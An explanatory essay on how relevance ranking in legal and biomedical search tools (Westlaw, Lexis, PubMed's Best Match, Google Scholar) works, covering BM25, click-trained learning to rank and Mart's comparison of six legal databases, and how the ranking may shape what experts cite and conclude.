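# How relevance ranking in professional research tools shapes expert conclusions

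## Professional search tools and the ranked list

Lawyers, judges, clinicians and scientists base their conclusions on documents such as court decisions, trial reports and journal articles. They find many of these through search tools. Westlaw and its rival Lexis hold court decisions and other legal materials. PubMed, run by the United States National Library of Medicine, covers the biomedical literature, and Google Scholar covers scholarly writing across disciplines. The user types a few words or a whole question, and the tool returns a list of documents. The list is now usually sorted by relevance ranking, which means the tool estimates how well each document fits the query and orders the documents by that estimate. This order saves time, but some librarians worry that it also affects what experts conclude.

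These tools search an index instead of scanning millions of documents for every query. The index is a table, built in advance, that records which words occur in which documents. *Best Match* (Fiorini, Canese and colleagues, 2018) describes how PubMed indexes each article field by field (title, abstract, author names, author affiliations) before anyone can search for it. A document missing from the index cannot appear on any list, however good the ranking.

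### One question in three tools

To illustrate the first legal search systems that accepted plain English, *DIALOG and Mead Join the Relevance Ranks* (Tenopir and Cahn, 1994) used a question about a government's obligation to warn military personnel about their exposure to radiation.

A lawyer can type a question into Westlaw in ordinary language. In the version that Tenopir and Cahn described, the software removed phrases such as "what is the", identified legal phrases by checking them against a stored list, dropped common words and searched for the rest. The lawyer gets a list of court decisions, each with a short synopsis by the publisher's editors. She is looking for precedent, an earlier decision that a court must follow, or may take guidance from, when it decides a similar case.

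A physician who treats veterans would do better to type "radiation exposure military personnel" into PubMed, because PubMed matches on all the terms in a query and words like "obligation" would exclude useful articles. She sees titles, each with a snippet of the abstract and her search words highlighted, beside filters and a chart of results by year. The articles deal far more with dose and disease than with legal duty, since the collection is biomedical. With luck, the list includes a systematic review, an article in which researchers gather all the studies on a question by a stated method and weigh them together.

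A historian might put the question to Google Scholar, which covers articles, theses, books and court opinions. Google Scholar aims to rank documents "the way researchers do", by their full text, where they appeared, who wrote them, and how often and how recently other scholarly works have cited them. A citation in this sense is a reference from one document to another. (Staff at the National Library of Medicine also call each bibliographic record in PubMed a citation, which can confuse newcomers.)

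The lawyer, the physician and the historian have asked the same question but may have three lists with no document in common. The results page also shows them little about why one item ranks above another. Some early systems showed more. TARGET, a ranked search that the database company DIALOG released in 1993, could display with each record a count of every search term and the percentage score that determined the record's rank. Kiester and Turp (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes* that PubMed users today have to open a separate page just to see which terms the software added to their query.

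### Classification and exact match

For most of the twentieth century, people sorted the court decisions that lawyers searched. John B. West's publishing house in St Paul, Minnesota, began to print decisions in the 1870s. Thomson Reuters' company history, *West Publishing Turns 150* (2022), dates the American Digest, an index to those decisions, to 1887 and the Key Number System to 1908. West's editors, who were lawyers, summarized each point of law in a decision in a headnote of a sentence or so, then filed the headnote under a numbered topic. By 2022 the scheme had 363 topics and more than 110,000 subtopics. A lawyer who had found one good case could use its Key Number to find all the other headnotes under that number, including those from cases that used none of the words she would have used.

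In the memoir *WESTLAW ... an early history*, Voedisch (2015), an employee who helped to build the service, reports the argument of West's lead editor that a search of the raw opinions can never find all the cases that matter, because hundreds of judges and clerks express the same rule in very different language. The editors' headnotes gave that rule a more uniform vocabulary.

The National Library of Medicine introduced a similar system for medicine, its Medical Subject Headings, in 1960. Indexers file articles under a controlled vocabulary, whatever words the articles use. The vocabulary began with 4,400 terms, was arranged in a hierarchy from 1963, and had grown to 29,917 terms by 2021. The *Preface* to the headings describes a flaw in the early manual scheme: if an indexer filed a paper on the causes, pathology and treatment of a disease under "therapy", people who looked under "etiology"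 would not find it. The indexer's choice of category was already part of evidence selection, the process that decides which of the available sources enter a judgement.

Computers brought a different method. Lexis went on sale in 1973 with the full text of selected legal materials. Westlaw followed in 1975 with headnotes only, a decision that Voedisch calls an error, and added the full text in January 1978. Users of both wrote Boolean queries, which join words with operators such as AND and OR. A lawyer might ask for

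radiation AND warn AND (soldier OR sailor)

and the system would return every document that met the condition and no others. Lexis users could also require one word to stand within five words of another, and Westlaw users could require two words to share a sentence. Such systems normally displayed the matches newest first. The method has a real virtue, which is that the searcher can always work out why a document is on the list. It also fails without notice. A decision that speaks only of "servicemen" does not meet the condition above, and nothing on the screen tells the lawyer that it exists.

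Two measures describe these failures. Let A be the set of documents that a search retrieves and R the set of all relevant documents in the collection. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, |A ∩ R| / |A|. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved, |A ∩ R| / |R|. If 40 decisions bear on the duty to warn and a search returns 50 documents, 20 of them relevant, its precision is 40% and its recall is 50%. The lawyer can judge precision by reading the list, but not recall, because the 20 missing decisions are not on it. Voedisch reports that headnotes and synopses led a Westlaw search to recall 15% more cases. West used that figure to sell its service against Lexis, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible because the editors' words often differed from the judge's and gave the query more words to match.

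### From date order to relevance order

Westlaw's WIN ("Westlaw is Natural") appeared in the autumn of 1992, and Thomson Reuters describes it as the first commercial search engine to rank results by probability. DIALOG's TARGET followed in late 1993 and FREESTYLE, from the owner of Lexis, in early 1994. These systems retrieved any document that contained at least one search word, rather than only those that matched the whole query. They gave more weight to words that were frequent in the document and rare in the database, adjusted for document length, and listed the highest-scoring documents first.

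When Tenopir and Cahn compared early relevance-ranking systems with Boolean search by the ratio of relevant records retrieved, Boolean search did better. TARGET reached 56% against 61% for Boolean search on DIALOG, and FREESTYLE reached 53% against 64% on the news service NEXIS. They focused on full-text newspapers and left out WIN, so the result may not carry over to law. They still thought ranked output suited people who browse until they have what they need and don't require a comprehensive search. By then, Westlaw's trainers were teaching WIN to new searchers first.

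In 2010 West launched WestlawNext, which ranked results using legal content, editors' classifications and the behaviour of earlier users. Its search page had a single box, and Plaintiff Magazine's *Westlaw’s new upgrade* likened the product to the offspring of Google and Westlaw. Google Scholar had already been ranking its results for some years. In 2007 its description of itself promised that "The most relevant results will always appear on the first page" (Google Scholar, 2007), but the current page no longer makes that promise.

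PubMed changed later and in stages. It opened free to the public in June 1997 and for years listed the newest articles first. On 22 October 2013 it added a relevance sort as a menu option. Canese (2013), in *PubMed Relevance Sort*, explained that the sort weighed how many search terms appeared in a record and in which fields, and gave some extra weight to recent articles. In 2017 the library replaced the formula behind that option with Best Match, which adds a second ranking stage that uses machine learning trained on users' past clicks. Fiorini and colleagues report that relevance order accounted for only 7.5% of PubMed searches in June 2017 and 12% in April 2018, even after a banner began to promote it.

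In November 2019, the National Library of Medicine launched a redesigned PubMed that sorted results by Best Match by default (Collins, 2019, *The New PubMed is Here*). The new site replaced the old one in May 2020. Users could still switch to date order, but a sort used in roughly one in eight searches two years earlier now applied to every search unless the user chose another. The library cautions that it did not design Best Match for comprehensive or systematic searches, the kind on which a systematic review depends.

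Ranked lists may be giving way to answers. Westlaw Edge, which Thomson Reuters released in 2018, recommended both documents and answers to legal questions. AI research assistants, which are built on language models, go further. They search, read sources and write a cited answer or review, so the expert may read the finished text without seeing the list behind it.

### A growing literature and a fixed first page

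The order of results matters little when there are few of them. A page of 20 results shows half the matches for a query that finds 40 articles, but only 1% for a query that finds 2,000. Biomedical searches have moved steadily towards longer result lists as the literature has grown. PubMed held 26 million records in mid-2016 and was adding more than a million a year (Canese, 2016, *PubMed Celebrates its 20th Anniversary!*). By November 2019 it held more than 30 million.

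Fiorini and colleagues found that over 80% of clicks on PubMed results fell on the first page. *Towards PubMed 2.0* (2017), by staff of the same government centre, reports that 80% of users never leave the first page, which is a stronger claim, since a minority of persistent users can account for many clicks. Both figures come from the years when PubMed listed the newest articles first, so people chose from the top of the list even though it held the latest papers and not the best matches. Fiorini and colleagues give the example of a search for "cancer related fatigue", where sorting by date filled the first page with articles that seemed to have little to do with the query.

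The longer the list of results, the more the selection depends on the rule that determines which ones appear on the first page. Relevance ranking usually serves users better than date order, which was crude, but they usually can't state the rule it follows, as any user could with date order.

### The argument in five premises

Kiester and Turp, both writing for health librarians, ask whether Best Match will bring clinicians to their answers faster or will bias what they find, given that clinicians seldom look past the first few results. The same worry applies to law and to science, and it contains several claims that can be true or false separately:

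1. The order of a ranked list comes from measurable stand-ins for relevance, such as word matches, clicks and citation counts.
2. Experts mostly use the items near the top of the list.
3. An item's place therefore changes how often experts cite it, over and above what its content would earn. This is a position effect.
4. What experts cite changes what they conclude.
5. The stand-ins depart from what professional duty asks an expert to find.

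If all five hold, relevance ranking shapes expert conclusions, and it does so in ways that the professions' own standards would not endorse.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The use of stand-ins for relevance is documented for PubMed, whose engineers had no large set of human relevance judgements to learn from and used clicks instead. The first-page figures support the claim about use of the top results, though a click shows only that someone opened an article. They do not establish that an item's position affects whether experts choose it. Good documents may collect clicks and citations because they are good, in which case a ranking that put them first would predict experts' choices without causing them. Testing for a position effect requires moving the same item up or down the list and observing whether experts' choices change.

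The least obvious step is from a change in what experts cite to a change in what they conclude. Courts often state the same rule in dozens of decisions, so a lawyer whose list begins with a different case may cite that case and give the same advice. Her advice does change if she misses adverse authority (a precedent against the position she is arguing) and nothing else on her list makes the same point. The effect of ranking on conclusions therefore depends largely on how often one source on a question can replace another.

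A ranking objective is the measurable quantity that engineers build a ranking system to maximise. It could fit a profession's duties badly and still do no harm, if experts know about the mismatch and search further. Kiester and Turp give the example of a recent systematic review that disproves an older trial. By the standards of evidence-based medicine, the review should rank first, even when the trial contains the exact phrase the clinician typed.

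There is no neutral order to compare relevance ranking with. West's editors could file a case under the wrong key number, and sorting by date put a good paper below twenty newer ones as soon as that many matched the query. The effect of relevance ranking is therefore the difference between what experts conclude when they see results in one order and what the same experts would have concluded from another.

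## What a ranking system counts as relevant

Engineers rank documents by proxies because a computer cannot measure relevance directly. How well the proxies serve experts depends on what the experts mean by "relevant". In professional work the word has several meanings, and a document can be relevant in one sense but not in another.

### Topic, usefulness and weight

Saracevic (2007) reviewed three decades of writing on relevance and treats it as both a relation and a measure, meaning that a document is relevant to something, in some respect, to some degree. He traces the distinction between relevance to a subject and relevance to a user back to 1959 and notes that the two sometimes conflict.

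Van Opijnen and Santos distinguish five kinds of relevance in *On the Concept of Relevance in Legal Information Retrieval*. Algorithmic relevance is the computed match between a query and a document. Another kind is the fit between a document and what the user already knows. The other three matter most to experts in any field. Topical relevance means that a document is about the subject of the search. Situational relevance, or usefulness, means that it helps with the user's task, such as advising a client or choosing a treatment. Domain relevance, or weight, is the document's standing in its field, regardless of who is searching. A supreme court's ruling normally carries more weight than a district court's, and a systematic review carries more than one of the trials it covers.

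Usefulness is the hardest of these to define. Van Opijnen and Santos borrow a test from the legal scholar Jon Bing, under which a source is relevant if the user's argument would have been different without any knowledge of it. A source is also relevant if legal norms require the user to check whether it would make that difference, or if the user thinks the check worthwhile. A decision can therefore be relevant even if the lawyer reads it and doesn't change the argument.

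A document's weight does not depend on the query, so a publisher can record it in advance. HUDOC, the case-law database of the European Court of Human Rights, divided nearly 57,000 documents into four levels of importance, and people assigned all but the highest level by hand. Most collections have no such labels. The Dutch public database gathered 370,000 court decisions in fifteen years, more than three quarters of which were considered too unimportant to publish in legal magazines. A tool that sorts that collection by topic alone gives minor decisions the same weight as leading cases.

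Two cases show how a document can be relevant in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose that the lawyer with the question about radiation and military personnel practises under an appellate decision from the 1950s that binds her court. The judge wrote of "servicemen", of "fallout" and of a duty to "apprise". The decision is on her topic, it determines her advice, and no other decision she could find has more weight, but its vocabulary doesn't match hers. A recent trial-court ruling from another state uses "soldiers", "warn" and "radiation" throughout, but her court is free to ignore it.

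Kiester and Turp raised the other case, in which a recent systematic review disproves an older trial. Say the trial found that a drug prevents relapse, and the review combined it with later trials and found no benefit. Both are on the topic, and the trial's title contains the exact phrase that the physician types. The review has more weight and is more useful, since a physician who reads only the trial may prescribe a drug that does not work. The trial is still worth reading, but mainly after the review.

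### The probability ranking principle

Most relevance ranking follows the rule of listing documents by their probability of relevance, highest first. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval, the study of search), Robertson (1977) examined when this rule is best.

Ranking documents in descending order of their probability of relevance gives a physician the highest expected precision and recall wherever she stops reading. Suppose she reads the first n results, which have probabilities of relevance p1, p2, ..., pn. She can expect to find p1 + p2 + ... + pn relevant documents, and replacing any of these results with one less likely to be relevant would lower that sum.

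Robertson showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. He thought the main problem was that it treats each document independently of the rest. For example, suppose that articles A and B report the same trial, so that either both help the physician or neither does, and the chance that they help is 60%. Article C reports a different trial and has a 50% chance of helping. If she has time for only two articles, ranking by the principle puts A and B first, which gives her a 60% chance of finding something useful. A and C would give her an 80% chance, because C can help when A does not. A lawyer faces the same problem when ten decisions that repeat a rule fill the first page and push down the one decision that limits it.

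Relevance also comes in degrees. One document may be almost certain to be slightly useful, while another has a 40% chance of settling the question. *Ranking in Principle* (Robertson and Belkin, 1978) compared ranking by degree of relevance with ranking by probability of relevance. It concluded that neither was adequate alone and that no single principle could replace both. The only general solution it found was to examine how every possible order would affect the user, which is infeasible because even 20 results have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

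The principle works with any sense of relevance, as long as someone can estimate the probability. In practice, text is easier to compare than usefulness. Cosijn and Bothma observe in *Contexts of relevance for information retrieval system design* that users judge relevance in several dimensions, whereas systems have traditionally matched queries to documents by algorithm or topic.

### BM25

BM25 is a widely used formula for scoring how well a document's words match a query. It gives extra weight to rare words, a practice in ranked search that grew out of *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972). That paper proposed that a search term's specificity should depend on how people use it across a collection, not on what it means.

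For a document D and a query Q, the score adds up one contribution from each query word t:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

In a common version, the rarity weight, or inverse document frequency, is

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.
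- L is the length of the document, and A is the average length in the collection.
- k controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. Engineers often set it near 1.2.
- b, between 0 and 1, controls how much the formula marks down long documents, which contain more of every word. A common value is 0.75.

Suppose the lawyer searches a million decisions for "warn soldiers radiation", and that "warn" occurs in 50,000 of them, "soldiers" in 10,000 and "radiation" in 5,000. The words' rarity weights are then about 3.0, 4.6 and 5.3. The trial-court ruling from another state and the binding decision are both of average length. The trial-court ruling uses "warn" three times, "soldiers" six times and "radiation" four times, so it scores 22.1. The binding decision contains only "radiation", and only once, so it scores 5.3.

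With these settings, one word can add at most 2.2 times its rarity weight to a document's score, however often it occurs. A decision that used "radiation" on every page but neither of the other search words would score below 11.7, about half the score of the ruling that has no authority over the lawyer's court. The limit is sensible because it stops a document from reaching the top by repeating one word. But the formula does not account for which court wrote the decision.

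BM25 estimates topical relevance from vocabulary. Publishers can improve the estimate by adding words, as West did with headnotes and as PubMed does when it maps a query to medical subject headings. Commercial legal tools use signals besides text.

### Learning to rank, and the measure NDCG

Engineers can adjust BM25's couple of settings by hand, but a system that also uses an article's age, type, popularity and dozens of other signals has too many settings for that. In learning to rank, engineers instead collect queries for which they already have some judgement of the documents' relevance, and an algorithm searches for the combination of signals that best reproduces those judgements.

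A standard way to score a whole ordered list is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It divides each document's relevance grade by log2(i + 1), where i is the document's position, so the first result counts in full, the second for 63% and the third for half. The sum of these discounted grades is the list's DCG. Dividing that by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfectly ordered list.

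In the physician's search, for example, the tool lists the older trial first, then an opinion article, then the recent systematic review. The table gives each article one grade based on how often users clicked it and another from a physician who knows the evidence. All the grades are invented.

| Position | Article | Share that counts | Grade from clicks | Physician's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
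| 1 | Older trial | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Opinion article | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Systematic review | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |

With the click grades, the DCG is 3 + 0.63 + 1 = 4.63. The best order (trial, review, opinion) would score 4.76, so the NDCG is 0.97. With the physician's grades, the DCG is 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the best possible is 3.63, so the NDCG is 0.69. Because the same list can score so differently, an NDCG figure means little unless one knows where the grades came from.

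LambdaMART, the learning algorithm that PubMed uses, is designed to raise NDCG in many small steps. It takes pairs of articles with different grades for the same query and calculates how much NDCG would change if they swapped places. The bigger the change, the harder it pushes the higher-graded article's score up and the other's down. It then builds a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the signals, to approximate these pushes, adds the tree's output to the scores and repeats the process. Swaps near the top of the ranking change NDCG most, so the strongest pushes occur there. Such a system is optimized for NDCG as computed from whatever grades the engineers supply.

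### How PubMed's Best Match produces a list

Best Match combines both methods. PubMed first translates the query, maps its terms to fields and finds the records that match. It then scores those records with BM25 and, according to the National Library of Medicine, gives recent articles a somewhat higher weight. Finally, LambdaMART re-ranks the 500 highest-scoring records.

The second stage of PubMed's Best Match sort re-ranks only the top 500 articles from BM25. If a broad query matches 5,000 articles and BM25 ranks the systematic review 600th because its abstract uses different words from the query, the second stage never considers it, so its date and publication type cannot help it reach the first page. When the National Library of Medicine added the second stage, it also capped the whole list at 10,000 records. Collins (2017) explains in *Updated Algorithm for the PubMed Best Match Sort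 Order* that it did so because people who sort this way typically click through records on the first page.

The second stage combines more than 150 signals of three kinds. Some describe the article alone, such as its publication year, type, length, language and past usage. *Towards PubMed 2.0* gives the number of abstract views within the last year as an example of a usage signal. Other signals describe the match between the article and the query, including the BM25 score, the number of query words in the title and 19 measures of how close together the query words are in the text. The rest describe the query itself, such as its length or how many results it returns.

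Fiorini and colleagues removed signals one at a time or in groups and measured how much ranking quality fell. Publication year, past usage and the BM25 score mattered most. Signals that describe only the query had a minor effect.

In the physician's case, date and type may favour the review. The text match favours the trial, and past usage may too, because a review published last month has had little time to collect views. The paper describes no signal that compares one article's findings with another's, so the ranking does not take into account that the review has overturned the trial.

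The relevance grades came from PubMed's own search logs. Fiorini and colleagues treated users' clicks as a "pseudo" gold standard and collected about 46,000 different queries. They kept only frequent queries followed by explicit user actions, because they needed several people's behaviour to estimate an article's relevance. They trained the ranking algorithm LambdaMART on a random 70% of the queries and tested it on the remaining 30%.

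### What the tests of Best Match measured

On the held-out queries, Best Match reached an NDCG of 0.48, compared with 0.15 for the 2013 relevance sort, which used an older word-weighting formula called TF-IDF. The grades in both the training and test data came from clicks, so the improvement shows that Best Match is much better at predicting which articles PubMed users click.

The team then tested Best Match on live searches between 1 March and 8 June 2017. Of the searches that users had chosen to sort by relevance, they sent a quarter, about 2.5 million, to Best Match and the other 7.5 million to the old formula. They also looked at 134 million searches sorted by date for comparison. They measured the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicked at least one of the top results.

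| Order of results | Click in top 20 | Click in top 10 | Click in top 5 | Click in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By date | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Old relevance formula | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Best Match | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Fiorini and colleagues emphasise the comparison with date order, where the click-through rate rose by 22% for the first 20 results and by 40% for the first three. But the users in the date-order group had not chosen the relevance sort, and they may have differed from those who had and been asking different questions. Many people search PubMed for an article or author they already know, for example, while the team recommends Best Match for topical searches. The comparison between the two relevance formulas is fairer because the team decided which one each search received. The gain there was about 8% for the first 20 results and 12% for the first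 three.

That is a real improvement, and the authors note that web companies usually count a relative gain of 1 or 2% as a success. The improvement is still much smaller than the threefold gain in NDCG, which they explain by noting that clicks depend on more than search quality. For example, a system that highlights matching words or shows snippets usually gets more clicks for the same results.

The click-through rate also does not measure the decisions that followed. A search counts as a success if the physician clicks the outdated trial and prescribes the drug, and as a failure if she reads in a snippet that the review found no benefit and closes the page. The experiment did not record what clinicians concluded from each list or compare those conclusions with the best evidence at the time, as a test of decisions would need to do.

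### The case for and against clicks

The engineers had practical reasons to use clicks. They had no existing set of human judgements and considered it impossible to produce one by hand. PubMed handled about 3 million searches on an average working day, and over 87% of its queries were unique, so a panel of physicians could have graded only a tiny fraction of them. Clicks take no extra work to collect, cover every subject in the database and come from people with real questions.

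A click reflects some judgement of usefulness, which word-matching methods such as BM25 lack. The user has looked at the title, and perhaps a snippet, and decided that the article is worth opening. But she decides before reading it, when she can't yet tell whether the study was sound or whether later work contradicted it.

Fiorini and colleagues list several weaknesses of training on clicks. Users often stop before they have looked through all the results, so a relevant article that nobody reached may count as irrelevant. A clicked article may turn out to be useless. The training also did not correct for position. They say a click on the tenth result should in theory count for more than a click on the first, because people are more likely to click what is on top. If nine in ten users look at the first result and only one in ten looks at the tenth, 90 clicks on the first and 10 on the tenth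 suggest that the two articles are equally attractive. Without a correction, the algorithm would treat the first as nine times as good and tend to keep it first. The team was experimenting with corrections when the paper appeared.

Kiester and Turp add that nobody, inside or outside the library, can tell who made the clicks or why. A user may choose the best of a poor set, or the first result that looks acceptable. Only some searches qualify as training data, so one group's habits may shape the results everyone else sees, and later clicks on those results could reinforce the pattern. This feedback loop is plausible, but Kiester and Turp don't measure it.

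Kiester and Turp draw on evidence-based medicine to criticize Best Match's standard of relevance. Evidence-based medicine ranks publication types by the strength of their evidence and treats age as a reason for caution. Kiester and Turp cite an estimate that medical information has a life of about seven years. They report that in recent testing of Best Match, articles well over ten years old appeared among the top ten results for some searches. They accept that the system uses date and publication type but find it unclear how much each affects the final order.

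I think the point about age needs more care than the point about type, because a large trial from fifteen years ago may still be the best evidence on its question.

 

Their objection is strongest where newer work has overturned the old article, because clicks can reflect this only if users already know about the newer work.

Kiester and Turp believe AI can benefit search and do not want the library to abandon the method. They suggest that an imperfect standard may be better than a first page so unhelpful that the user gives up. They also cite a test by Sampson, in which Best Match ordered the results of a search for a systematic review and placed three times as many relevant records in the top fifty as date order did. This is better evidence than the click-through rate, because researchers decide which studies belong in a systematic review, regardless of what other users clicked. But expert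 searchers had designed those queries, and Kiester and Turp want the test repeated with queries that clinicians and students actually write.

### Citation counts and Google Scholar

Google Scholar's stated ranking signals include citations, which PubMed's engineers do not mention. Google does not publish the weights, so outsiders have tried to infer them from the order of results. In *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, Beel and Gipp (2009) concluded that citation counts had the most weight. They found that a search word in the title also helped a paper's ranking a great deal, while its frequency in the full text hardly mattered. They thought the tool was better suited to finding standard literature than work that departs from the mainstream.

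*Ranking by Relevance and Citation Counts* (Rovira, Codina and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result by comparing the order of search results with their order by citation count. Of the four academic search tools studied, citations had the strongest influence in Google Scholar and in Microsoft Academic, which has since closed. Both studies observed the ranking from outside, so they can show that highly cited works come first but can't fully separate the effect of citations from that of other signals that accompany them. Google may also have changed its formula since.

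Citing a paper usually takes more thought than clicking on it. The person citing it has usually read at least part of it, and has put their name to the reference. But two problems with using citation counts to measure a paper's weight matter in the physician's case. The older trial has had years to collect citations, while the new review has had months. The trial's count also rises when an author cites it to refute it, as the review does.

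Citations suit law better because judges cite earlier decisions as authority for their own. Van Opijnen and Santos therefore regard the network of citations between decisions as an obvious way to estimate legal weight where nobody can label every document by hand. The binding decision from the 1950s might do well by this measure if later courts relied on it. But a simple count of citations would mix approval with criticism. Shepard's, a long-established index of citations between cases, avoids this because its editors also record what kind of relation each citation expresses. A ranking that used those records could distinguish decisions that courts follow from those they have rejected.

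### PubMed's ranking in 2026

The design that Fiorini and colleagues published in 2018 still appears to be in use. In a help page current in January 2026, the National Library of Medicine described the same two stages and the same figure of over 150 signals. The library announced no change to Best Match in its ten latest PubMed-related notices in the NLM Technical Bulletin, which run from June 2025 to 27 November 2026. It could have retrained the model without a notice, so the weights of the signals may have changed. Kiester and Turp point out that the order of results for the same search can change anyway as new articles and clicks come in.

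Two recent changes are easy to mistake for a new PubMed ranking. In September 2025 the library replaced the search in PubMed Central, its separate archive of full-text articles, as NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Central (PMC) Beta Search to Replace Current Search* (2025) announced. On 24 September 2026 it launched Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that starts from one PubMed record and maps up to 200 closely related articles. The tool finds them by analysing titles, abstracts and keywords, according to NCBI Insights' *A New Way to Explore Connections in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

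Linked Discoveries addresses part of the problem with the older trial. In its announcement, NIH (2026), the library's parent agency, acknowledged that traditional ways of finding literature "can favor already prominent or frequently cited work". A physician who opens the trial in the new tool can see the reviews, retractions and citation links around it on a graph or a timeline, so she is more likely to notice the review. The tool does not assess a study's quality or determine whether others have replicated it. She also still sees the ordinary results page first and has to open the tool from there.

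In September 2026 the National Library of Medicine opened the SPARK Challenges, which offer $500,000 in prizes for AI systems that search PubMed and a database of genetic studies by meaning, not just by matching words. In one PubMed task, entrants must retrieve the specific publication that answers a biomedical question. Another requires a written answer with citations. Solutions are due by 15 January 2027.

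## Who decides the ranking rule

The National Library of Medicine has published how Best Match works. Commercial vendors publish much less about their ranking rules, so outsiders have to infer the builders' choices from the results.

Such choices matter even when the task looks mechanical. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) describes an experiment in which three groups of programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent and the third a detailed written specification. Given the same record of a car's driving, their programs issued from zero to 661 tickets. The programmers had to settle points that a speed limit leaves open, such as how far over the limit a driver may go before it counts as a violation.

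The builders of a legal search engine have many more decisions to make. They decide whether to list a case that contains only four of the five search words, which phrases to treat as legal terms, and how much weight to give search words that appear close together. Mart, who directed the law library at the University of Colorado, measured how much the lists differ when six companies make these decisions separately.

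### Fifty searches in six databases

Her test relied on the main legal databases holding nearly the same reported decisions of the US federal courts. A search limited to one court therefore covers almost the same documents in each database, so any difference between the result lists comes from the software and from whatever the publisher has added to the decisions.

Mart compared Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. She took many of her fifty searches from an earlier study of her own and built the rest around legal concepts from recent law review articles. Each search was a string of plain keywords with at least one legal phrase or concept, such as "administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement". She wanted searches that a lawyer might type after a little thought. Each had to return at least ten cases in every database, so her team changed the court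 fifteen times, reworded three searches and discarded two.

Five research assistants judged the top ten results from each database, 3,000 in all. For each search, Mart gave them a short statement of what the researcher was looking for, such as cases on whether an administrative search requires a warrant. A case counted as relevant if it might help with that problem in any way, even by analogy, because a lawyer making a quick first pass would keep it for closer reading. This standard mixes topical relevance with usefulness and does not account for a decision's weight.

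About 40% of the results appeared in only one database's top ten. Another 25% appeared in two, 15% in three and 9.5% in four, and just under 7% appeared in all six. These are shares of the sixty places on six lists of ten. On Mart's averages, those places hold more than 35 different cases, and fewer than one case per search appears on all six lists. Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) used Mart's results to compare Lexis and Westlaw alone and found that 72% of the cases were unique to one of them.

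The databases also differed in how many of their results the assistants judged relevant:

| Database | Relevant in top ten | Relevant in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

By Mart's count, 33% of Westlaw's results were both relevant and unique to it, compared with 20% for Lexis. A lawyer who read only the first ten results in another database would therefore miss about three relevant cases in Westlaw's top ten.

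Mart could only speculate about why the two oldest services did best. They have the longest records of user behaviour and have invested most in classification. In her earlier study, 61.7% of the cases found through West's Key Numbers were relevant, compared with 36.7% for the largely computer-generated topics in Lexis. This fits the idea that editors' work still helps, but the comparison doesn't distinguish the editors' contribution from the users'.

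### What the disagreement proves

The finding that the tools disagree is solid, because it requires only a comparison of case names. The relevance figures are less certain. Mart had all five assistants judge the same five searches and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.50, below the 0.67 that content analysts commonly require for even tentative conclusions. However, whoever judged a search judged its results from all six databases, so a lenient assistant raised all six scores together. The 27-point gap between Westlaw and Casetext therefore probably reflects a real difference, but the four-point gap between Fastcase and Ravel may not. The assistants also ran the searches themselves, so they presumably knew which database had supplied each case and could have favoured the databases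 they trusted.

A "unique" case in this study may also be less rare than it sounds, because a case missing from Google Scholar's top ten might rank eleventh. One of the searches returned between 25 and 1,730 cases, depending on the database, so the lists usually ran well past the part the assistants read.

Disagreement also doesn't mean that any of the lists is bad, since one decision can often serve the same purpose as another. Mart thinks the variety can help, and compares searching several databases to stocking a library with treatises by more than one author. She also points out that a list with only two relevant cases may be the best if those two are the leading cases in the field. Judging that would have required an expert in each area of law.

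The study does not show that lawyers' arguments differ as a result, because nobody in it wrote a brief or advised a client. Harvard Library Innovation Lab suggests only that users of different databases "might" cite different cases. In the ABA Journal, Mart went further and told lawyers who start with a keyword search that the divergent results "will frame the rest of your research". But lawyers seldom stop after one search. Mart cites an experiment in which one researcher entered ten searches in seven minutes to reach a case she had in mind. Users of different databases may still reach the same cases by searching repeatedly and following citations from one case to the next. Testing this would require an experiment in which lawyers work on the same problem with different databases and an assessor compares what they write.

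As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the fifty-search comparison. Mart did repeat one search, "right to receive information", which she ran in four databases in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of the ten Lexis results were new in 2016, although all seven cases had been in the database in 2013. Fastcase returned ten new cases, only two of them decided since 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten in a different order. Across the four databases, 28 of the 40 results appeared in only one database in 2013, and 27 of 40 did in 2016. This is only one search, but it suggests that databases continue to disagree with each other even as their individual results change.

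The percentages in the table describe software that is now about a decade old. LexisNexis bought Ravel in June 2017 and Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023, so a repeat of the comparison today would include fewer competing designs.

### What vendors disclose

Vendors usually name the signals they use but not how much weight each one gets. Mart gathered their disclosures from promotional material, help pages, a video and emails from executives. Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw uses Key Numbers, headnotes, citations between cases and records of how other customers have used documents. LexisNexis listed how many of the search words a case contains, how close together they are, how prominent the decision is and how recent it is. Casetext named word frequency, citation count, date and jurisdiction. Researchers could not see which synonyms the software added to their searches.

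Undisclosed details can change the results in ways that few users would guess. Mart gives the example of a search for "agency follows clear congressional intent" in the reported decisions of one federal trial court in Michigan. In Westlaw, choosing the court before searching gave 2,920 cases, while searching first and then filtering by court gave four. In Lexis the count was 338 either way, because its engineers had decided that the order should make no difference. Google Scholar returned 652 cases, Ravel 216 and Fastcase 68. A lawyer who saw four cases could easily conclude that the court had rarely addressed the question.

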